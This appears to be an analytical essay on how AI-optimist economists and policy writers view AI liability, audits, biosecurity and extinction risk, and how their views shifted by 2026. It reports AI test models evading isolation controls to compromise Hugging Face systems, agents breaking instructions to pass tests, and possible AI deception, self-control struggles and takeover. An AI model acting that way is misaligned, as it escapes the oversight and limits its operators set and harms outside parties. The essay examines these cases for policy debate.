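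Whether this threat is enough depends on how much the developer saves by choosing a lenient organization and how likely the commission is to shut that organization down. Suppose the lenient organization would cut the developer's yearly cost from $10 million to $2 million. If there is a 10% chance each year of a shutdown, and the developer would need a year to get certified elsewhere, the threat costs it an average of $1.2 million a year. The developer would still choose the lenient organization because it saves $8 million a year. To deter it, the penalty would have to be much harsher, for example by removing legal protection for harms that had already happened. The commission might also hesitate to close an organization that certified most of the big developers, since that would expose them all to lawsuits at once.

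To address very large harms, Ball suggests that the full protection could stop at, say, $500 million of damage. Above that, courts would either presume that the developer had been careful unless victims proved otherwise, or give the developer no protection.

### Hanson's extra damages for near misses

Hanson, who thinks a runaway AI is very unlikely, still proposed a precaution against one in 2023. He would make AI owners strictly liable for certain harms, meaning liable however careful they had been, and require them to carry insurance. The damages would rise steeply if the accident looked like the beginning of a runaway:

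D = (M + H) × Fᴺ

Here *D* is what the owner pays, *H* is the harm to the victims, *M* is a fixed extra amount, *F* is a multiplier greater than 1, and *N* is how many of eight warning signs contributed to the harm. The first seven signs are that the AI was improving itself, acting as an agent, working on a wide range of tasks, deceiving people on purpose, changing its values greatly, fighting its owner for control of itself, and stealing property. The eighth is that the owner monitored it negligently.

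Suppose *M* is $1 million, *F* is 2 and the AI does $10 million of harm. The owner pays $11 million if none of the signs are present, $88 million if three are, and about $2.8 billion if all eight are. Because of *M*, an incident with five signs would cost the owner $32 million even if it did almost no damage. The owner and its insurer would therefore have a strong reason to prevent small accidents that show these signs.

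A recent incident illustrates how courts might use the formula. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes internal cybersecurity tests in which its models, running with reduced safeguards, got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. A court would easily find that the models were agents and could do a wide range of tasks, but the lawyers would dispute whether the monitoring was negligent. With *F* at 2, a finding of negligence would double the amount owed.

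This plan is closer to Ball's than it may seem, because most of Hanson's signs concern what an AI does on its own, and Ball accepts that a company should probably pay if its model escapes and starts defrauding people. Mowshowitz also likes strict liability. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Pick Your Poison*, he firmly opposes laws that dictate training methods and would rather hold developers responsible, perhaps even criminally, when an AI does something that would be a crime for a person.

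Like any liability rule, Hanson's plan can prevent extinction only if smaller accidents come first and people recognize them. Insurance might also be hard to get. Ball notes that in the 1980s, vaccine and airplane makers struggled to find affordable coverage, or any at all, because of uncertainty about liability. If the law requires insurance and no insurer will sell it, Hanson's plan becomes a ban on that AI, which he presumably doesn't want.

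### Audits of the companies' own promises

California and New York now require large developers to publish safety plans, but no one is responsible for checking that developers follow them. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* (Ball, 2026) compares this to requiring Walmart to report its income without having an auditor. The essay came out in February, after OpenAI said its new coding model had helped build itself. Within a day of that model's release, The Midas Project, a safety group, accused OpenAI of breaking California's SB 53. Ball didn't take a side, but he pointed out that people were settling the question by arguing on the internet.

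Ball wants private organizations to verify that AI companies follow their plans, and to report their findings publicly and privately. These organizations could also tell the government how automated AI research is affecting jobs, competition and national security. A federal agency would oversee them. No new law is strictly necessary, since an insurer could require an AI company to pass an audit before covering it. Ball estimates that financial audits cost public companies less than 0.1% of revenue on average, which would be under $20 million for a company with $20 billion in revenue.

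Ball warns that audits might cost too much for new companies, that the industry might capture the auditors, that auditors might join the industry in lobbying against newcomers, and that audits might turn into box-checking. He also discloses that he advises an AI insurance startup and owns a small stake in it, so he could profit a little if insurers began to require audits.

Safety researchers responded well. A commenter from the AI Futures Project broadly agreed and added that AI was then speeding up research only modestly. Lawmakers have also taken up the idea. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reports that auditors under Illinois's SB 315 would check whether a company follows its own safety plan. A federal bill, GAAIA, would go further and have licensed auditors judge whether the plan is good enough, although the version Transformer describes doesn't require the company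 to act on their advice. OpenAI also supports mandatory outside reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

AI auditors have a harder job than financial auditors, who can compare a company's reported cash with its bank statements. An AI auditor can confirm that a company ran the tests it promised but may not know whether the tests mean anything. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of auditing has gotten ahead of the science. She writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Companies report good scores on alignment benchmarks, but it's hard to tell whether training has only taught the models to do well on them. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, adds that the systems are changing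 faster than the methods for evaluating them.

Auditors also need access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside safety researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found that the pilot program looked much more restrictive. As long as the company sets the terms, it can keep evaluators away from whatever worries it most, but a law or an insurance contract could prevent this.

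In May 2026, as the White House considered vetting models before release, Ball and the law professor Kevin Frazier proposed a voluntary alternative. Lawfare describes it as a "kick the tires" plan, in which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal office that tests AI models, would examine the models. In his June essay, *What Should Be Done*, Ball explains why he objects to holding models back for longer. He writes that a frontier model earns back much of its cost in the few months before competitors catch up, and that companies are building data centers on the assumption that they can sell to the whole world (quoted in Willison 2026).

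If a model earns $6 billion above its running costs in its first six months, a one-week delay costs its developer about $230 million. That's a serious loss if the government delays only that company. But if every leading developer had to wait equally long, competing models would also arrive later, and most of the profitable period would be postponed rather than lost. The cost argument against delays is strongest when they apply to only one company or don't apply to foreign rivals.

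### Protecting society and paying for research

Smith worries most about AI-assisted bioterrorism, and there are several ways to defend against it. Developers can train models to refuse dangerous requests, automated laboratories can guard against hackers, and companies that sell synthetic DNA can check orders for dangerous sequences. Ball favors screening DNA orders for the same reason. Judging by his March post on regulating AI like a weapon, Smith may be open to stricter rules than Ball.

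If nine out of ten DNA sellers screen their orders perfectly, an attacker can still get the DNA from the tenth. More accurate screening can't fix this, so even someone who dislikes regulation has a good reason to want a law requiring all sellers to screen, ideally in every country that sells DNA.

Ball told 80,000 Hours that the government should also develop better outbreak monitoring and AI-assisted cyberdefense. He thinks some measures are good however the technology develops. Outbreak monitoring would catch natural pandemics as well as engineered ones, and secure software keeps out ordinary criminals. More secure software would also have made it harder for the models that got into Hugging Face to do so, so it offers some protection against AI that acts on its own.

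His favorite example of justified early action, the new encryption standards, has already become urgent. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #197* that US agencies and eight large technology companies have urged a rapid switch to the new methods in response to recent advances in cryptography. The standards already existed, but replacing the software on billions of devices takes much longer than writing a standard, and attackers can exploit whatever is still unprotected.

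Cowen's grants for alignment research address loss of control more directly than anything else the optimists support. Pethokoukis thinks a much larger federal program might be warranted. Such research needs no new regulator, but it improves safety only if companies use the results, which can also make AI more powerful. Alignment researchers helped develop the method of training models on human ratings, which helped turn ChatGPT into a product that millions of people wanted. Cowen would probably see this as support for his view that safety and progress are inseparable, but someone who wants more time before AI becomes more powerful would consider it a drawback.

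### Measures that make sense either way

Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.01% can support most of these measures. Published safety plans help customers and investors, audits discourage false advertising, and better biosecurity saves lives in an ordinary pandemic. Hanson's extra damages cost almost nothing if the warning signs never appear. Several measures also produce evidence that could change the optimists' minds. Ball and Kokotajlo recommended transparency partly because it was "lower-downside" than other rules.

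The optimists also like measures that can be undone. A legislature can easily repeal a reporting rule, and an insurer can change its terms next year. Ball's licensed private regulators would be harder to undo, because developers would lobby hard to keep their protection from lawsuits and the regulators would lobby to keep their customers. A public choice economist should expect the arrangement to outlive its usefulness, as Ball expects a government agency to.

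### Where they stop

Ball, Cowen and Hanson reject pauses and bans. Ball also opposes requiring government approval to release a model. He admits in his February essay that the country mostly relies on faith in AI companies, but he doesn't want the government to set safety or cybersecurity standards for them yet. He thinks officials would probably write bad ones.

Safety advocates want more than that. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) asks companies that automate their research to understand how their systems are trained and tested even after machines take over the work, detect AI agents that misuse computing power, quickly tell their governments about potentially catastrophic risks, and protect critical software from theft. Ball's disclosure rules would cover part of the reporting to governments. His auditors could check the rest of these measures only if a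 company had included them in its own plan.

The deeper problem is that the audits may be too infrequent. In what Ball calls the bearish case, automated research leads to noticeably better models every one or two months, so six to twelve could come out between the yearly audits in his 2025 plan. Suppose an auditor approves a company's safeguards in January, and a model in April turns out to be good at evading them. The company might disclose this promptly, and its insurer might raise the premium, but none of the measures the optimists accept would require the company to stop. If it continued, the private regulator could take away its certificate, but that would only allow people to sue it.

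Dario Amodei, whose company, Anthropic, would have to obey any such rule, agrees that the list is too short. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), he writes that transparency laws and similar measures "are not enough," and that safety advocates focused on them because nothing else seemed possible. Jack Clark, another of Anthropic's founders, reports that about 1,337 employees of AI companies have asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research. OpenAI, where Ball works, now lists pacing among its policies as well, though Ball doesn't necessarily share that position.

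The optimists can answer that the government already has the power to stop a company, as it showed in June, and that it lacked good information. They are partly right, because an official with a credible audit would make better decisions than one with a rumor. But somebody would still have to decide what evidence justifies a halt, and that is much harder to agree on during an emergency, with billions of dollars at stake every week.

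How much this matters depends on how capable one expects AI to become. In *AI #174*, Mowshowitz was delighted that Ball was joining OpenAI, but he thinks Ball takes human-level AI seriously without facing what superintelligence would mean. If AI stays roughly within human abilities, people will probably have time to read the disclosures, sue careless developers and improve the rules. If AI far surpasses human abilities within months, which Ball considers possible, the accepted measures might do little more than record how people lost control of it.

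In the table, a dash means that the measure plays no real part in the writer's public case.

| Measure | Ball | Cowen | Hanson | Smith |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing safety plans and new capabilities | Yes | – | – | – |
| Certification by private regulators | Yes, if voluntary | – | – | – |
| Liability for AI harms | Yes, except misuse of a certified company's models | – | Yes, with insurance and extra damages | – |
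| Independent audits | Yes | – | – | – |
| Government testing before release | Yes, if voluntary | Accepts limited oversight | – | – |
| Biosecurity and cybersecurity | Yes | – | – | Yes |
| Alignment research | Yes | Yes, and funds it | Would leave most of it until later | – |
| Government approval before release | No | Prefers informal oversight | – | Has asked why AI isn't regulated like a weapon |
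| Pauses and bans | No | No | No | – |

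## How have the optimists' views changed since 2023?

Noah Smith has changed his mind about AI risk more openly than any other optimist. In 2023 he saw no plausible way for a language model to end humanity, and by early 2026 he put the chance that AI causes extinction or the collapse of civilization at about 10%. Dean Ball and Tyler Cowen have also changed their views, but mainly on policy and on what AI can do. Others have barely changed theirs. A gloomier tone doesn't prove that a writer's estimate of the risk has risen.

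### Noah Smith

Smith's *LLMs are not going to destroy the human race* (2023), subtitled "It's just a chatbot, dude," listed six ways humanity could die out fairly quickly, including nuclear war, bioweapons, mass suicide and extermination by robots. Smith then asked how a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, could cause any of them. He wrote that nobody sensible would let a chatbot's text launch missiles, and that robots don't act on text. A terrorist could ask a chatbot how to make a weapon, he argued, but it could only repeat what a determined search would find anyway. He accepted that a chatbot might talk people into destroying themselves, but said that cults and despots already do that.

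Smith wrote that a true AGI might kill everyone, but he doubted that LLMs had brought one any closer. His argument therefore depended on LLMs continuing to do nothing but generate text. A commenter objected that hardly anyone in AI safety feared the chatbots of 2023, and that people in the field worried instead about how fast the technology was improving and how hard it was to control. The objection was to the weak point in Smith's argument, and he reached much the same conclusion three years later.

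Smith was still fairly relaxed about AI risk in December 2025. In *My thoughts on AI safety* (Smith, 2025), he compared guessing what a superintelligence would do to ants guessing, five million years ago, what humans would do to anthills. He admitted a superintelligence might kill us all. But he thought a species that never invents anything for fear of extinction would stagnate, and that our ancestors could have rejected farming on the same grounds. He also expected an AI powerful enough to control the physical world to prefer peaceful coexistence to genocide, because smarter people and richer societies tend to be more peaceful.

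We can learn little about machines from that pattern among humans. Rich societies are peaceful partly because they depend on trade with one another, but an AI that ran its own mines, chip factories and robots wouldn't depend on anyone. Smith himself likens an AI takeover to what European settlers did to Native American civilization, and the settlers' wealth and technology didn't make them peaceful.

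Two months later, on February 13, 2026, Smith wrote that we would all be "sleeping next to a tiger" for the rest of our lives. His evidence was mostly about what AI could do. It was winning gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and solving open math problems, and Spotify's co-chief executive had said that the company's best developers no longer wrote code.

In his follow-up post, Smith wrote that he had always expected something posthuman to replace humanity eventually, and that his sick rabbit had only made him describe it more glumly. But he said his fear of a catastrophe that kills people had grown.

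Smith wrote that he had failed to see that computer code is a language like any other. In one respect, code is even easier for a model to learn, because engineers can check automatically whether a program works. A model that writes and runs code can operate other software and work for hours without a person, so it is more than a chatbot. Smith still calls his oversight "a big miss," although the technical advances behind these abilities didn't exist in early 2023.

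The same change explains why he now worries most about engineered pandemics. In 2023 he thought of a chatbot as something terrorists could use like a search engine. But an AI agent, a model that carries out long tasks on its own, could do much of the skilled work for them. He also expects competition to remove the people who might notice, because a laboratory that has someone check every step will be slower than one that doesn't. He isn't optimistic that laboratories everywhere, including in China, will accept the delay.

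He still doubts that robots will rise up soon. Robotics is rudimentary, so AI will need people to act for it in the physical world for years. It also lacks the long-term memory to survive without them. He wants some people to work on the problem in the meantime.

### How Smith arrived at 10%

In early 2026, Smith put numbers on the change in a second debate with Liron Shapira, which Shapira published as *This Top Economist's P(Doom) Just Shot Up 10x!* In December he had given a 0.1% chance of extinction, and he said he might have given 1% for a collapse of civilization. He now put the chance of either at about 10%. Almost all of the increase came from the risk of people misusing AI, because he hadn't changed his mind about superintelligence. The "10x" refers to the increase in his estimate for collapse. When Shapira suggested a 5% chance of a collapse from which humanity never recovers, Smith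 replied that he couldn't give a useful number.

His method for reaching 10% was weak. By his own account, he asked several leading AI models for an estimate, and they started at about 1.5%. He then "badgered" them with further considerations until their estimates reached 10% and stopped rising much. Pressing a model only toward higher estimates will usually raise its number, whether or not the risk is higher. He also looked at a 2023 study of forecasters, whose answers clustered near zero and near 10%, and decided that people should act as if the second cluster were right. That may be a prudent way to act when forecasters disagree, but it doesn't show that 10% is the best estimate.

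Smith explains the increase by describing AI as developing from a chatbot into a genie and then into a god. He saw agents stick to their instructions through long tasks without supervision. He had expected a very capable AI to soon waver or follow its own goals, which would warn people in time. This obedience frightens him because some owners will want to kill people, though Caplan, who also expects AIs to obey their owners, finds it comforting.

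According to Smith, the economist Chad Jones has had a similar change of view. Jones used to expect AI's greatest benefits and dangers to arrive together, but now expects the dangers first. If the dangers do come first, Jones's models of the trade-off are too favorable to AI. They compare the risk with the benefits of longer lives and enormous wealth, but people would face much of the risk before they had either.

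Smith surprised Shapira by finding it reassuring when AI agents go off track. A disobedient agent might refuse to help a murderer. Smith compares such an agent to Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 declined to treat a false alarm as an American nuclear attack. Small failures also alert companies and governments, which rarely take a danger seriously until they have seen a minor version of it.

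The second reason is better than the first. An agent that breaks its instructions to do well on a test hasn't shown that it would refuse to help a murderer, and disobedience is also a danger. Suppose nine percentage points of Smith's 10% estimate come from misuse of obedient AI and one from AI acting on its own. If an incident shows that agents are less obedient than he thought, he might cut the first figure to eight and raise the second to two, leaving the total at 10%. The incident would then make people safer only if somebody acted on the warning.

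Smith now thinks people aren't scared enough of AI, though a couple of years earlier he would have said they were about as scared as they should be. He said a 10% risk was "high enough to justify drastic action," but didn't know whether that should be a pause or something else.

Smith partly blames Yudkowsky and his followers for this, because officials in Washington dismiss warnings about a machine god. He thinks governments never take drastic action against something that has never happened. For instance, the United States began to watch fertilizer sales closely only after the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing. The encryption standards that Ball admires are a partial exception, though they were not drastic. Smith advises safety advocates to start with bioterrorism, which officials can more easily imagine.

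He also said his estimate would fall if someone proved that a sufficiently deadly and contagious virus is very hard to engineer, or that users can rarely get an agent to drop its safeguards. It would rise if someone found a plausible new way for AI to kill people. Experts can investigate all three possibilities now.

### Dean Ball

In 2024 Ball treated the disasters that SB 1047 was meant to prevent as science fiction and wanted policy to be based on known facts. In 2025 he advised the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy on AI, then returned to think-tank work and his newsletter.

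In Ball's view, the facts changed over the following winter. Between December 2025 and February 2026, he published reflections on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5, an account of how he used coding agents, and two essays on the automation of AI research. In November he had told Tegmark that people have always used computers to make better computers without the process running out of control. By February he wanted outside auditors to check what AI companies were doing as they automated their own research.

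Ball's policy therefore changed more than his estimate of the risk of extinction, which was 0.01% in the debate with Tegmark. His case for audits doesn't require a higher figure, because automated research could affect jobs, competition and national security long before it threatened anyone's survival. The same coding agents that Ball was using that winter had alarmed Smith, but Smith thought first of terrorists, while Ball thought first of the companies' unverified promises.

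Dean Ball joined OpenAI in July 2026, so his later public statements come from an executive of a leading AI company. In October he lectured at Harvard as OpenAI's head of strategic futures. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports that he attacked an assumption he finds common in the industry, that machines will inevitably take over running companies and governments. "I despise the silent consensus," he told the audience. He said people accept this outcome because they think it's inevitable, not because they think it's good.

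His evidence was that people who hold this view have overestimated the speed of change. If someone had described today's AI to them five or ten years ago, he said, they would probably have predicted far more unemployment than there is. Comparing predicted and actual unemployment is a fair test of a forecast about jobs, but it is less informative about who makes decisions, because a company can keep all its employees while managers increasingly approve whatever an AI recommends.

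Ball admitted that he might be wrong, and said that the evidence would be autonomous AI companies beginning to beat human competitors. In that case, "many foundational tenets of liberalism may well have to go out the window." Economists could measure this by tracking the market share of firms with few or no human managers.

Ball was more pessimistic about security. He expected incidents involving AI agents to become worse, larger and faster, and he expected governments to build much of frontier AI governance "in a state of crisis." In 2025 he had argued for waiting until dangers such as loss of control were better defined, and Wiblin had warned him that this could mean acting too late. Rules written in a crisis are a likely downside of waiting, and Ball now seems to expect them. He could answer that earlier rules would have been wrong anyway.

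OpenAI's own test agents had caused one of the incidents Ball had in mind, the Hugging Face break-in of July, and his prediction of worse ones doesn't flatter his employer. But OpenAI would have to obey any early rules, so it also benefits when people think that serious rules will come only after a crisis. Ball held most of these views before he took the job, but the job gives him a reason to emphasize some of them over others.

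### Tyler Cowen

In 2023, Cowen was radically agnostic about where AI would lead. When OpenAI released its o3 model in April 2025, he wrote on Marginal Revolution that he thought it was AGI. He added that AGI would not be much of a social event in itself, because people would need a long time to learn to use it. The same model outscored the virologists in the test that Smith later cited as a reason to fear terrorists.

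Cowen's announcement that AGI had arrived, by his own definition, about two years after his 2023 essay also supports part of Alexander's reply to that essay. Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that when nobody has any idea how soon something will happen, the answer is sometimes "soon."

In August 2026, Cowen wrote in The Free Press that "not much" could stop or significantly slow the advance of AI. He argued that AI has overcome many major hurdles and that the path to further progress is clear. He expected economic and political events to affect the exact speed, but the logic of the technology to matter more than anything else.

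He thought it possible that investors have created a bubble and that some big AI companies will go bankrupt, but he argued that what AI companies have already learned and built would survive. He pointed out that Amazon, eBay and Google kept growing after the internet bubble burst in the early 2000s, and that builders kept building homes after the housing crash.

This argument is probably right that a crash would not stop AI, but it is less certain how much a crash would slow it. A house lasts for decades, whereas AI chips become outdated within a few years, and each new generation of models has needed more money than the last. After the crash of 2000, the Nasdaq index took 15 years to regain its peak. A similar loss of confidence could delay the next few generations of models while leaving today's in use.

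The history of bubbles is less useful for judging political restraint. Two months before the essay, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models for 18 days. The withdrawal stopped sales but not research, so it doesn't refute Cowen. It does show that a cabinet secretary can decide with one letter who may use a leading model.

Cowen is now far more confident about what AI can do. He sees a clear path to further progress and is now agnostic only about the technology's effects. His views on policy have also changed somewhat. In March he accepted a limited, permanent government role, and in July he signed the economists' *We Must Act Now* statement.

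His view of the consequences has changed much less. He still expects growth to rise only modestly, and according to the headline of Lichtenberg's May article, his main concern is adjusting to a new reality, not mass unemployment. He still gives no probability of extinction, and still asks safety advocates why the danger doesn't show up in market prices. Yet the better he thinks AI will become, the more it matters whether people can control it, and neither his confidence about progress nor his growth forecast shows that they can.

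### Writers who held firm

Rohit Krishnan, who writes the newsletter Strange Loop Canon, started from nearly the same position as Smith. Smith added a note to his 2023 post saying that Krishnan had expressed the same ideas much better. In *The AI vibe shift*, written after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, Krishnan still called the idea of an existential threat fanciful. He thought that many people who feared AI were starting to agree with him.

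His reasons are close to the economists'. People adjust to new technology at human speed, AI doesn't instantly fix the problems it is applied to, and shortages of time, energy or materials limit growth. He also cites the mathematician John von Neumann, who warned in 1955 that by 1980 the world would be dangerously small for the explosive power people would have. Krishnan notes that seventy years later there are about three times as many people, and wars between states kill fewer of them. This shows that a very intelligent pessimist can be wrong, but it is weaker evidence that the danger was small, since nobody could have written such an essay if a nuclear war had ended civilization.

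Krishnan also argues that engineers make technology safe as they build it, because nobody would drive a car that sometimes exploded. Customers do press companies for safety, but they mainly care about harm to themselves. In the Hugging Face break-in, the victim was another company, and the models were running in an internal test that no customer had bought. Economists call such harm to outsiders an externality, and it is their standard reason for thinking a market may produce too little safety.

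One of his pieces of evidence has also aged badly. He noted that Chinese companies had released powerful models with little safety training and that there had been "no worldwide Pentagon hacks." A year later, AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, and The Harvard Crimson reports that a hacker used agents to breach more than a hundred company websites in October 2026. These attacks were far less serious than a worldwide Pentagon hack, but if the earlier lack of attacks was evidence against the danger, they are some evidence for it.

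Krishnan's argument about the cost of regulation is stronger, and it doesn't depend on believing that AI is safe. Alexander had estimated that proposed American safety rules would add only 1% or 2% to AI companies' costs. In *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, Krishnan objects that this is true only if companies can keep the required testing separate from the rest of their work. If a company spends $25 billion training a model and $25 million testing it, the tests cost 0.1% as much as the training. But if the tests also delay the release by two weeks, and the model would have earned $1 billion a month, they delay nearly $500 million of revenue.

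Pethokoukis has kept both his position and his tone. In July 2026, he complained in *FP! Week In Review #41* that "Down Wingers," his name for people who resist technological progress, had held an obscenely strong position in society for half a century. He was writing about opposition to data centers, so the remark isn't a considered answer to people who fear extinction. Caplan had to change his mind about what AI can do after GPT-4 got an A on his exam, but he later argued that AIs will obey their owners, and his estimate of the danger is about the same as before.

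Some people outside this group have gone much further than Smith. In *The Education of a Doomer* (2026), a blogger describes how he went from excitement about AI to extreme concern. He too began with the economists' observation that automation eliminated 99% of the jobs of 1790 without causing mass unemployment, but his views also shifted on alignment, control and whether people would stagnate as they deferred to AI.

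### The autumn of 2026

That post appeared on September 8, the day Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic. Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, agreed and put the chance at more than 10% within ten years.

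Coxon disclosed no misconduct and no secret test results. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complains that he gave no examples and proposed no law. She also reports that he gave up his Anthropic shares. Giving them up is good evidence that he meant what he said, but it doesn't show that he was right.

Smith (2026) responded within a week in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, pointing out that such warnings were not new. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, had left Google over similar fears in 2023, and Kokotajlo had left OpenAI in 2024. AI researchers' median estimate of 5% to 10% was also years old, and their average was higher, at 15% to 20%. One more researcher's agreement gave readers who already knew this little reason to change their estimates. The break-in at Hugging Face was an event rather than an opinion, so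 it was better evidence.

Smith now wanted to make skeptics "properly scared," and China as well. He had told Shapira that a small disaster would be useful if it warned people, and once one had happened, he tried to use it that way. He also reported on a new essay by Amodei, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for a coordinated slowdown and cited Hugging Face and the prospect that AI would soon improve itself without human help. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly agreed.

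Cowen and Yglesias spent that week on their dispute over market prices, a dispute that didn't depend on anything Coxon had said. In his Harvard lecture, his first long public response to the autumn's events, Ball was more alarmed about cyberattacks than about extinction.

By November, Smith (2026) had begun to question, in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, whether the safety debate should focus on recursive self-improvement and on slowing AI down to prevent it. This was not a return to the optimism of 2023, because neither of the disasters he had described to Shapira requires an AI that improves itself. A terrorist with an obedient agent would be enough, and so would an agent that misunderstood its instructions.

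His post also shows that economists are still far from conceding that AI will improve explosively. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that AI progress has sped up but that each further step takes more resources than the last. They concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely. METR, the testing group, looked at Anthropic's internal data and guessed that AI had caused about 80% of a recent acceleration there.

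These findings are compatible. If each step costs twice as much as before but a company spends four times as much, it takes steps twice as fast. Spending can't keep quadrupling, so the later pace depends on how much of the extra research AI can do cheaply. Hanson and Yudkowsky had the same dispute in 2008, before there were measurements.

In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Williams (2026) separates two claims in predictions of imminent superintelligence, one about direction and one about speed and scale. Smith, Ball and Cowen have all moved closer to safety advocates on direction. Cowen and Ball still disagree with the advocates about speed, and the job market's slow response gives them reasonable grounds.

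### Did the changes follow evidence?

| Writer | Earlier claim | Latest claim | Reason for the change | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith | Language models can't end humanity (2023) | About a 10% chance that AI causes collapse or extinction | Models can write and run code and obey through long tasks | Estimate and tone; he wants stronger policy but doesn't say which |
| Ball | SB 1047 guards against science fiction (2024) | Audits are needed, and incidents will get worse (at OpenAI since July 2026) | Automated AI research and recent cyberattacks | Policy and tone |
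| Cowen | Nobody can foresee where AI leads (2023) | Not much can stop AI, and some oversight is better than none | AI's progress, and fear that a government without control will seize it | View of AI's abilities, and policy slightly |
| Caplan | Enthusiasm for AI resembles mass hysteria | AIs will be superhuman but obedient | GPT-4's exam results | View of AI's abilities |
| Krishnan | Existential risk is fanciful | The same, after GPT-5 | None | Nothing |
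| Pethokoukis | Proceed carefully, and don't shut AI down | The same, with doubts about rapid superintelligence | None | Nothing |

The clearest changes followed evidence. Smith and Ball both changed their views in the winter of 2025–26, when coding agents had become good enough for them to see the results themselves. This was months before Coxon's resignation made the subject fashionable and months before Ball joined OpenAI. Caplan changed his view of what AI can do because of an exam he had set himself. The evidence supports the direction of Smith's change much better than his figure of 10%, and evidence was not the only influence on one of his gloomiest posts.

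Among the writers whose views have changed least, some have said more clearly than others what would change their minds. Cowen has named market prices and a testable model, and says he would revise his growth forecast if he saw inefficient institutions rushing to use AI. Prices could respond before a disaster, but investors may react late, as they did with COVID. Krishnan has not specified what would change his mind, though his remark about the Pentagon implies that serious hacking would.

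In 2023, Hanson listed eight signs that an accident might be the start of an AI runaway. He meant the list for setting damages, but it can also be used to test his own estimate of the risk, which was well under 1%. The Hugging Face agents showed at least two of the signs, acting as an agent and working on a wide range of tasks. These are the two least alarming, and nearly every commercial agent now shows both. Signs such as deliberate deception or an AI fighting its owner for control should worry him more.

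Caplan's bet with Yudkowsky provides no such warning. It has a date and a clear condition, but Caplan loses only if humanity goes extinct.
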